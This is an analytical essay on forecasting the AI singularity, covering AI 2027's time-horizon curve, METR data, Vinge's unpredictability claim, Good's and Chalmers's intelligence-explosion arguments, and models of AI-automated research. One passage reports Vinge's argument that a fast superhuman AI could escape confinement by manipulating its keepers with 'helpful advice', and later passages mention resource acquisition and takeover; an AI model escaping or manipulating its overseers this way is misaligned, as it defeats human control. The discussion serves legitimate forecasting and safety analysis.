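In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. A supporting forecast estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of its two methods extrapolated the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with 50 per cent success, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The forecast required 80 per cent success instead.

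The forecasters gave about 40 per cent probability to a constant doubling time and about 40 per cent to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the total time for all the doublings on the second curve is

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The starting level does not appear in the sum, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months wherever it starts. An AI that began with a time horizon of one nanosecond would take more than 39 months to reach 15 minutes. Its time horizon would then exceed every longer duration, including a trillion years, in less than three weeks.

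Written as a formula, with H₀ as the starting level and t in months, the curve is

H = H₀ / (1 − t/40)^6.58

This is von Foerster's type of curve with a different power. It reaches infinity because each doubling time is shorter than the last by a fixed percentage. Doubling times of 36/9, 36/10, 36/11, 36/12 months and so on (4, 3.6, 3.27, 3) are almost the same as these at first, and the third differs by only a day. But by Ord's test they never lead to infinity, because their sum grows without limit. After 40 months, the time horizon would have doubled about 17 times.

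The forecasters did not need the infinity, since they stopped using the curve once AI reached the time horizon they thought a superhuman coder required. Eli Lifland set that horizon at 10 years and Nikola Jurkovic at 1.5 months. Their central assumptions were a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months. At 2,000 working hours a year, a constant doubling time would reach Jurkovic's level after about 45 months and Lifland's after 73. With shrinking doubling times, the curve reaches them after 29 and 37 months. The two dates are closer together because the curve is approaching infinity, so a large disagreement about what AI must be able to do has little effect on the forecast arrival date.

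The best-known critique is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. The physicist objected that the forecast treated the 10 per cent as certain, although it was among the most influential numbers in the model. The forecasters argued that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. But titotal doubted that this holds for language models, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from. The forecasters also cited the recent speed-up in METR's data, which supports some faster curve but not this one in particular.

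titotal also found that even the "exponential" version was faster than exponential, because the model separately assumed that AI would speed up research. When titotal ran that part backwards, it implied that progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 per cent. A graph that the group had shared widely as its prediction turned out not to come from the model at all, which Lifland confirmed.

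Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo thanked titotal, promised corrections and paid a $500 bounty. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and defended publishing an imperfect model because it let others see and criticise their reasoning. The critique is strongest against the curve, and gives much less reason to think that superhuman coders are far away, since that depends on how fast AI improves.

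In June 2025 Lifland replaced the model's fixed 10 per cent with a range of values. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 has an adjustable setting for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets. At a setting of 1, the horizon grows exponentially with effective training compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The forecast is still sensitive to this setting, but users can now see the assumption and change it.

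### What METR's measurements can tell

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR's first estimate, published in March 2025, was that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019.

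Progress has therefore sped up, and an exponential at the old pace no longer fits. The shorter doubling time could mean that doubling times will keep shrinking, or that progress switched once to a faster exponential. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, favoured a single switch, from about threefold growth per year before 2024 to about tenfold per year since. It predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

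A doubling every 3.6 months is also tenfold growth a year, so the expected slowdown had not appeared by November. The pace had not clearly risen during 2026 either. This is weak evidence against a curve in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, because each estimate averages over many months.

The level of the time horizon is not enough to determine which curve is right. Over the 20 months from March 2025, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives 22-fold growth, and the curve with a shrinking doubling time gives 48-fold growth. The measured rise was about 27-fold, but METR had also changed its tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible systematic errors in the human completion times could move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

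Doubling times were more stable in that analysis, changing by less than 10 per cent. However, the analysis could not rule out that more skilled people were given METR's harder tasks. This would make those tasks look shorter than they are, so the measurements would understate recent growth and could hide the acceleration that forecasters are looking for.

Both curves below start from November 2026 with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

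| Months from November 2026 | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| 12 | 10 times | 14 times |
| 24 | 102 times | about 1,380 times |
| 36 | 1,024 times | infinite |

Six months of new data would show almost no difference between the curves. Two years of data would show a clear difference, provided METR could still find tasks long enough to measure it.

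*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the increase probably comes from AI helping with the research. That help could keep shortening the doublings, but one twofold increase in speed does not show that it will.

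In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that the original *AI 2027* curve puts the 80 per cent time horizon more than 100 times higher than OpenAI's and Google's internal data show. Those data cover AI's work inside companies, which is messier than METR's tests, so they do not refute METR's trend. But a curve that fits one set of tasks may badly overstate progress on another.

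### Testing a date

A reader can check whether a forecast date comes from the data or from the curve, often with nothing more than a spreadsheet.

One way to check whether a date comes from the choice of curve is to fit a rival curve that has about as many adjustable numbers as the original but no infinity. titotal fitted two curves to METR's early data, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the data almost equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a time horizon of a few months. Even a curve of the same type may give a very different date. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a population doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the power is 1.17 instead of 0.99.

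One way to test a predicted date is to refit the curve without the most recent data. If the date keeps moving as new data are added, its stated margin is probably too narrow. Roodman's median date was 2031 using data up to 2000 and 2047 using data up to 2019, so 19 more years of data moved it 16 years later. A stable date doesn't prove the forecast is right, either. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted their doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The estimates seemed to be converging on 2026 just before population growth began to slow.

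If a forecast assumes the same pace of progress but starts from far weaker AI, its date for a given ability should move much later. A Reddit user tested this on the *AI 2027* simulation by replacing the starting time horizon of 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds. That is 36 doublings lower, which would add more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months per doubling. The median arrival date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026. The forecasters replied that they would have thought strong acceleration much less likely if AI had really been that weak. That is reasonable, but it means the date rested on their judgement that the acceleration was due to begin at about the level AI had reached in 2025.

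## The claim that nothing beyond can be predicted

A forecast date, even a sound one, leaves open what happens afterwards. Vinge's best-known claim is that nobody can say.

Vinge first met the problem as a writer. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on a reference site about AI safety, quotes him recalling that he wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

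In his 1993 essay, Vinge extended the problem from novelists to everyone who thinks about the future. He argued that people forecast with models based on their experience of human-level minds. Once smarter minds drive progress, what happens will depend on decisions people cannot foresee, so the existing models fail and, in Vinge's words, "must be discarded". The key premise, stated more bluntly on LessWrong than in the essay, is that to predict an agent, you must be at least as smart as it is.

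Vinge supported that premise mainly with analogies. He asked whether running a dog's mind at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time would produce any human insight. He called a sped-up human mind "weak superhumanity" and a mind of a different order "strong superhumanity". His argument depends on the strong kind, because a human mind running a million times faster would get a great deal done, but we would still recognise its aims and its way of thinking.

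### Ignorance, unknowability and irreversibility

The image of a horizon, which lets no signal out and nothing back, brings three claims about the future with it:

- **Ignorance:** we know little about what comes after the singularity.
- **Unknowability:** nobody on this side of it could know more, however hard they tried.
- **Irreversibility:** once the world crosses the line, there is no way back.

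An irreversible change isn't necessarily unpredictable. Scrambling an egg is irreversible, but anyone can predict the result. Pinball is the opposite case, because the ball's path soon becomes unpredictable but you can always play again. AI Impacts, a research group, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks the ball bounces off. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

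That calculation is a proper argument for unknowability because it identifies a limit and shows that effort can't overcome it. The limit applies to a superintelligence as much as to us. Our present ignorance about life with superintelligence is much weaker evidence of unknowability, because it might only mean that few people have worked on the question. The physics of black holes doesn't support the claim either, since physicists can calculate what a traveller would meet beyond the event horizon.

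Vinge argued separately that the singularity would be irreversible. He thought that competition would defeat any ban on superhuman AI, and that confinement would also fail, because a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers could give them "helpful advice" that would also set it free. His argument about confinement is a prediction of what a superhuman mind would do, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no such prediction is possible.

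### The objections of 1998

In the discussion that Hanson organised in 1998, Bostrom objected mainly to the claim that what follows the singularity is unknowable. He called this a very strong claim, since it means that nobody could know, as well as that nobody does. He regretted that some people had made it part of the definition of the singularity, where it tended to create "a mental block". Anyone who truly believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not predict how present actions would affect the world afterwards.

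The point about steering exposes a conflict in Vinge's essay, but it does not refute him, because a discouraging belief can still be true. Vinge also wrote that "we are the initiators", free to set initial conditions that make the outcome less hostile, though he admitted that the right nudge might not be clear. Choosing between initial conditions only makes sense if we have some idea where they lead.

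Hanson disputed the analogies, including Vinge's comparison of people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people. He replied that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people have general language and several sciences of mind, and groups of people manage systems that no single member understands. He thought our view of the future fades "into a fog of possibilities, as usual", without a sharp horizon. He granted that the most competitive new minds might require concepts we lack, but saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us. He may be right, but following an explanation afterwards is much easier than making a forecast.

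Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the mailing-list debate, considered the analogy from the animal's side. A butterfly doesn't understand people, but it treats them as large animals to avoid, and that is often enough. A crude model can therefore predict the few things its user needs to know, but it can also omit something fatal, as the butterfly's model omits insecticide.

The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that an event is predictable to some degree whenever we have grounds for giving its possible outcomes different probabilities. Before the 1996 US presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified giving him a high probability of winning. By that standard, the world after superintelligence would be unknowable only if every description of it were equally likely, which is very hard to believe.

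Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, although his intuition still favoured the strong version of his claim. Over the previous five or ten years, he had also come to find a less extreme possibility more plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be little deeper than a person's but would draw on extraordinarily good intuition. He planned to keep speculating about such minds, and thought that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" in a slow transition.

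Hanson came to mostly accept that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and concluded that they really disagreed about timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that another billion years of technology could produce a world we find very hard to picture. Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years of superhuman AI. If Hanson is right, much of the supposed unpredictability is ordinary long-range uncertainty that arrives early, and the argument for it has to depend on how fast change will happen.

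### What stays predictable when the moves do not

The 1998 debate left open how anyone could predict a mind without predicting its decisions. Yudkowsky later explained this with chess in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He believes that Garry Kasparov is a better player than a lesser grandmaster, Mr G, but he is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. In any position, he would guess the same next move for both, the best one he can find himself. His belief is about the result of a game between them, which he expects to end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov.

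Predicting who will win a game can be far easier than predicting the moves. If a player has 20 legal moves at each of 40 turns, there are about 10⁵² possible sequences of moves. Someone with almost no chance of guessing the sequence may still be almost certain who will win.

Yudkowsky can predict the outcome because he knows what Kasparov wants and that Kasparov is good enough to get it. Similarly, when a friend drives you to the airport through a city you've never visited, you can predict where you'll end up without being able to predict the turns, provided the friend wants you to catch your flight and knows the way.

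Arbital illustrates the point with an imaginary chess program, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random according to the probabilities you would give to each possible move by IBM's Deep Blue. At every turn, you have the same expectations of both programs' next moves. But you should expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to ruin its position sooner or later. An unexpected move by Deep Blue is probably strong for a reason you missed, while an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

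A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) noted that you also can't predict the moves of an opponent who plays at random, but you can be fairly confident of winning. So you can't infer the result just from how hard the moves are to predict. You need to know how the opponent chooses them. You can also predict an outcome without predicting the steps when no intelligence is involved. As a commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* noted, if you set a thermostat to 20°C, you know what the room's temperature will be without knowing when the heating will switch on.

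The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) argues by contradiction in *Unpredictability of AI* that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. Someone who could predict them could also make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

The conclusion concerns only precise and consistent prediction of specific actions. Yampolskiy says that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that the limit applies to people without machine aid, since someone with a copy of the program could run it. The limit also doesn't apply to games simple enough for people to know perfect play, such as noughts and crosses.

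Chess, however, is a favourable case for prediction, because its rules define every possible move and both players' goals are known. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that the program won't knock the board over. No rules list every possible action in the world at large, where a smarter agent may use facts that nobody else has discovered. Yampolskiy quotes a comparison with history, in which people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth could do, although both had the same kind of brain.

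### How far physics, economics and goals constrain the future

Physics gives the most secure predictions. Nielsen's examples include special relativity, which suggests that signals can't travel faster than light, and a 1982 result that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states. The proof used only facts physicists had known since the 1920s. Physicists therefore learned something about every future technology without foreseeing any particular one, which is good evidence against the claim that nothing beyond the singularity can be predicted.

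But physical limits only rule outcomes out, and relativity allows both a flourishing civilisation and a lifeless planet. Bostrom went further and predicted that a superintelligence would expand into space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Physics sets the maximum speed in that forecast, but the expectation that a superintelligence would expand at all comes from an assumption about what it would want.

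Economics allows more predictions about behaviour, but they depend on more conditions. Bostrom thought that if several independent agents competed after the singularity, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable, though he suspected there might not be several such agents. Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about future institutions, because institutions are hard to forecast even within existing societies.

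Some intermediate aims may be predictable even without competition. Arbital gives the example of finding a huge, well-designed alien machine. If it contained superconducting cables, we could guess that they carried electricity efficiently, even without knowing what the electricity was for. The general idea, which AI theorists call instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek some of the same means, such as energy. This supports a forecast that a capable agent with ambitious goals would acquire resources, but not a forecast of how it would use them.

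If people design a superintelligence's goals, forecasters could use those goals to predict what comes after the singularity. Bostrom reasoned that people will create the first superintelligence, so they can influence its values, and that it will be powerful enough to make the world fit those values. Forecasters would then need to find out what its makers value. He imagined the future as a small number of "tracks", each leading towards the state that best satisfies one such value.

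This constraint could let us predict the most, but it is the least secure, because it depends on the makers getting the values they intended. In 1998, Bostrom thought only a serious mistake would prevent that. Yampolskiy points out that people may not know a system's overall goal precisely, or may know only something as vague as "make the world better". Even when the goal is precise, the result can be unclear. Bostrom gave the example of a universe that contains as much pleasure as possible, and nobody knows what such a universe would look like.

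### Confident forecasts from behind the wall

Writers who say that nobody can see past the singularity often describe what comes after it. Vinge predicted that the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived, and that the world afterwards would have extremely high-bandwidth networks. He also discussed human extinction and near-immortality, but as possibilities, which is more consistent with saying that the future can't be predicted. At the 1998 symposium, Yudkowsky wrote that he could not model the singularity, yet he was fairly sure that its moral value would vastly outweigh humanity's.

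*What the Singularity Actually Means* (Magnus, 2026), whose prose an AI wrote from a human's outline, still defines the singularity as the point past which we can't really predict anything. The reason it gives is that artificial superintelligences will essentially be running things, which is itself a large prediction about what happens past that point.

If nothing beyond the singularity were predictable, there would be no basis for predicting abundance or extinction, or for assuming that things will probably turn out fine. Forecasters can instead argue, as in the chess example, that the outcome is predictable even though the steps are not. People make this argument when they say that a hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity but cannot say how. The argument is coherent, but it needs evidence about the system's goals and capabilities, which the claim that nothing can be predicted does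 not provide.

A claim of ignorance can also hide an assumption about probability. Yampolskiy writes that infinitely many paths lead to every desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are unsafe. This is a reasonable warning about side effects, but it gives no probability of disaster unless we also assume how an AI would choose among the paths. Counting the paths would be the right method for RandomBlue, but for an agent that selects its actions, we need to know how heavily its goals weigh against harm.

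### The claim as a forecast

Magnus concedes that you can identify a prediction horizon only from its far side. That is true if all prediction stops at the horizon. But if accuracy only declines, people can measure the decline as it happens, provided they say beforehand what they expect to become harder to forecast, how far ahead, and by how much.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Perfect forecasts score 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Suppose forecasters now score 0.15 on questions about new technology one year ahead and 0.22 on similar questions ten years ahead. If AI made technology advance ten times as fast, and speed were the only difficulty, their one-year forecasts should worsen to about 0.22. A worse score on comparable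 questions would suggest that smarter minds are harder to predict for reasons other than speed.

Vinge's claim could then read: "Within two years of AI taking over most research, unaided people's forecasts of which technologies will appear in the next year will score 0.25 or worse. Their forecasts of who will win contests with known rules and goals will stay about as accurate as they are now."

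## Self-improving AI as the cause

Vinge's claim about prediction applies once minds smarter than ours are driving progress. Most people who expect that to happen quickly think the cause will be recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, which then helps build AI that is more capable still. I. J. Good made the standard argument for this in 1965.

### The premise Good left out

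Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. His argument then runs:

1. Suppose an ultraintelligent machine exists.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

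The conclusion follows from the other three steps only if each gain in design ability produces another gain that is large enough, and comes soon enough, to keep the process going for many rounds. Good never stated this premise.

As Ord notes, Good took for granted that each machine could design the next. But that alone is not enough for an intelligence explosion. If every machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, the 25th successor is more than ten times as good as the first machine. But if the gains shrink fast enough, as in Walsh's example, every machine still designs a better one and none ever passes a fixed ceiling. Even the tenfold improvement would take two and a half centuries if each design took ten years, and few people would call that an explosion.

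### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers put the argument more carefully. He wrote "AI" for machine intelligence at the human level, "AI+" for anything above it, and "AI++" for a machine as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. His premises were:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
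3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers argues that AI++, or AI far beyond human intelligence, will arrive before too long unless something prevents it. He allowed centuries for the first step, human-level AI, and decades for each later step, which is far slower than the explosion most people now have in mind.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build better ones. Chalmers's examples were disasters, active prevention and disinclination (nobody wanting to build the next system). Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agrees with him that disinclination is the most likely defeater, though not a very likely one. Chalmers also discussed structural obstacles, such as diminishing returns or an upper limit to intelligence. The condition "absent defeaters" rules out wars and bans but not diminishing returns,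 so the step to AI++ needs separate support.

Chalmers made Good's missing premise explicit as the proportionality thesis: whenever a system becomes more intelligent, it gets better at designing other intelligent systems by the same proportion. In the example above, this is the assumption that the gain stays at 10 per cent every time.

Chalmers offered little evidence for the thesis. He pointed out that a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person let Alan Turing design a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many people at least as intelligent as Turing could not have designed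 a computer. Both replies undermine the example, but neither shows that the thesis is false.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He considers this an extraordinary claim that its supporters must back with strong evidence, and he gives four further reasons to doubt it.

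Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas get harder to find. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 US-approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold. He argues that the decline comes from the problems, not the researchers, so AI systems doing research would face it too.

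The chip example supports his conclusion less than it appears to. Research productivity fell eighteen-fold while progress stayed steady, so chipmakers needed 18 times as much research, or about four doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. So each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings in the number of transistors, even though ideas were getting much harder to find. At that ratio, progress would have accelerated if the chips had been doing the research.

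Thorstad also objects that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of a calculation becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole runs only ten times faster. Research has similar bottlenecks, since mining materials and building factories are hard to speed up a thousandfold. This is a good argument against unlimited acceleration, but not against a tenfold speed-up.

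He also points to physical limits. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more densely produces more heat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. But these limits mostly affect hardware, and recent arguments for an intelligence explosion rely on better software running on existing chips. Hutter accepts that physics probably rules out a literal infinity, but thinks today's computers are so far from the physical limits that reaching those limits would still transform the world.

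Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues' survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance grew only linearly. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and Thorstad doubts that anyone would call today's computers 33 million times more intelligent.

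This result depends partly on the choice of scale. For chess and Go, the survey used Elo ratings, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a straight line in rating points is an exponential in odds. The objection is still valid against anyone who treats a graph of computing power as a graph of intelligence. But self-improvement depends on how much AI research a better system gets done, which neither transistor counts nor chess ratings measure.

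### A weaker claim that may be enough

*Rebooting the Singularity*, by a philosopher and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, responds to critics such as Thorstad by distinguishing a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. Davidson and his co-author argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, but has much better arguments for it and faces less compelling objections. They also defend the strong version, using data on progress in machine learning and a new mathematical model of when strong growth would occur.

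The talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* presents a similar view. According to its abstract, the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but it is credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's capabilities enough to matter for safety.

A hundredfold improvement in one year, followed by a long plateau, would fit that description. It would also be consistent with most of what Thorstad says, because he argues against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude. The distinction therefore removes much of the disagreement, but someone who adopts only the weak version can no longer assume what people usually infer from the strong one, such as machines with almost unlimited powers. If both versions are called "the singularity hypothesis", readers may not notice that the claim has changed.

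### The returns-to-research model

The strong version depends on whether better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson and Daniel Eth, illustrates this with a toy example in which the amount of hardware is fixed and AI does all the research.

Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Research effort keeps growing, but progress slows down because each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last. If each doubling instead needs only one and a half times as many papers,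 the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and progress accelerates. The dividing line is exactly twice as many papers, where every doubling takes two months.

The full model comes from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The other two parameters describe the obstacles to research:

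- **λ, stepping on toes:** researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast.
- **β, fishing out:** the easy ideas go first. If β is 1, the percentage growth rate halves each time software quality doubles, unless research labour grows.

If research labour grows at a steady percentage rate, software quality eventually grows λ/β times as fast. This ratio, called the returns to research (r), is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For chips, the rough calculation above gave an r of about 5.

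So far L could stand for people. Once AI does all the research, L depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Writing C for the fixed amount of computing power, L = CA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent p is above 1 when λ is greater than β, which is the same as r being above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p itself, so his values are not comparable, although both have their threshold at 1.)

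The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month and that λ is 1.

| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | First five doublings (days) | Total for a 32-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 days |
| 1 | 2 times | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 days |
| 3 | 1.26 times | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | 73 days |

Even with r at 0.7, when progress is slowing, software improves 32-fold in ten months. According to Forethought, this is perhaps similar to the current yearly improvement of leading AI systems from all sources, including more hardware. So a value below 1 rules out acceleration, but software could still improve a great deal within a year.

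That year would also start with a sudden increase in research labor. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. An AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day's research work, so the same computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers. The calculation assumes that AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's systems. Researchers at Forethought warn that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

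The model also differs from Good's argument in that, if A is efficiency, growth in A means more AI researchers but not necessarily smarter ones. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as a lower bound, since AI could also work on increasing its own intelligence. That is reasonable, but evidence that r is above 1 is not yet evidence for machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

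### What the estimates of r are worth

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the number of people working on them has grown. Forethought relied most on an analysis of computer vision by the research group Epoch AI, which gave 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates in other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

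These figures cover only some kinds of progress. Forethought estimated that improvements made after a model's main training might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities by another factor of two. Its best guess became roughly 1 to 4. It then cut this to about 0.5 to 2 because the historical data come from years when researchers' computing power was growing, while the model assumes a fixed amount. Each adjustment is a judgement, and together they are larger than the gap between the vision estimate and the threshold.

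Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, and the 90 per cent intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only one of these intervals lies wholly above 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that their measures of both research input and progress were very imperfect. For instance, they estimated the number of researchers in a field by counting people who had published papers in it.

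Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic, calculated that with the average estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, so what now takes a year would take five weeks.

The average λ of 1.40 is odd, because stepping on toes should keep λ at 1 or below. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. A likely explanation is that computing power was growing at the same time and the estimate includes some of its effect. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. If growing computing power has also inflated r, as Chan and colleagues think possible, the speed-up might not happen at all.

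Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes from earlier estimates that the evidence for hyperbolic growth in software is inconclusive, but that such growth is plausible enough to prepare for. The paper also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence.

A precise-looking model can make such numbers seem more reliable than they are. A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a follow-up to Forethought's report, objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates came from guesses by five AI lab employees. The commenter didn't mind crude estimates but worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

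### Whether scarce computing power blocks the loop

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to run themselves. Suppose software becomes ten times as efficient while the number of chips stays fixed. If a useful experiment means training a model of some fixed ability, a lab can now run ten times as many experiments. But if a useful experiment has to be a certain fraction of the size of the largest training run, the lab would have ten times as many AI researchers but could run no more experiments than before, because the largest run still uses the same number of chips.

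Whether software alone could produce an intelligence explosion depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. A 2025 analysis by Whitfill and Wu, which Chan and colleagues cite, suggests that it could not if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The data are limited, and nobody has established whether experiments do have to grow this way.

Researchers at Forethought are fairly optimistic about small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI systems doing research might also design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, and concentrate on improvements that need little computing power, such as changes to the software around a finished model.

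The best counterargument is that some ideas bring large gains only at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones with little. Researchers may have kept finding easy improvements partly because each new generation of hardware let them work at a scale nobody had explored before. With fixed hardware, that source of improvements would disappear, and r would fall.

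Training time is a separate constraint, since the largest runs can take three months or more. Labs could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With software 30 times as efficient, a lab could train a model in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computing. Ord showed that a true singularity would require the time for each round to shrink towards zero, but a rapid but finite acceleration would not.

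### What AI was doing inside the labs in late 2026

AI now does a large part of the work of building AI. AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Code is only part of research, so Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduced a broader measure of how much research and development AI performs. The share that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August, according to Chan and colleagues. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

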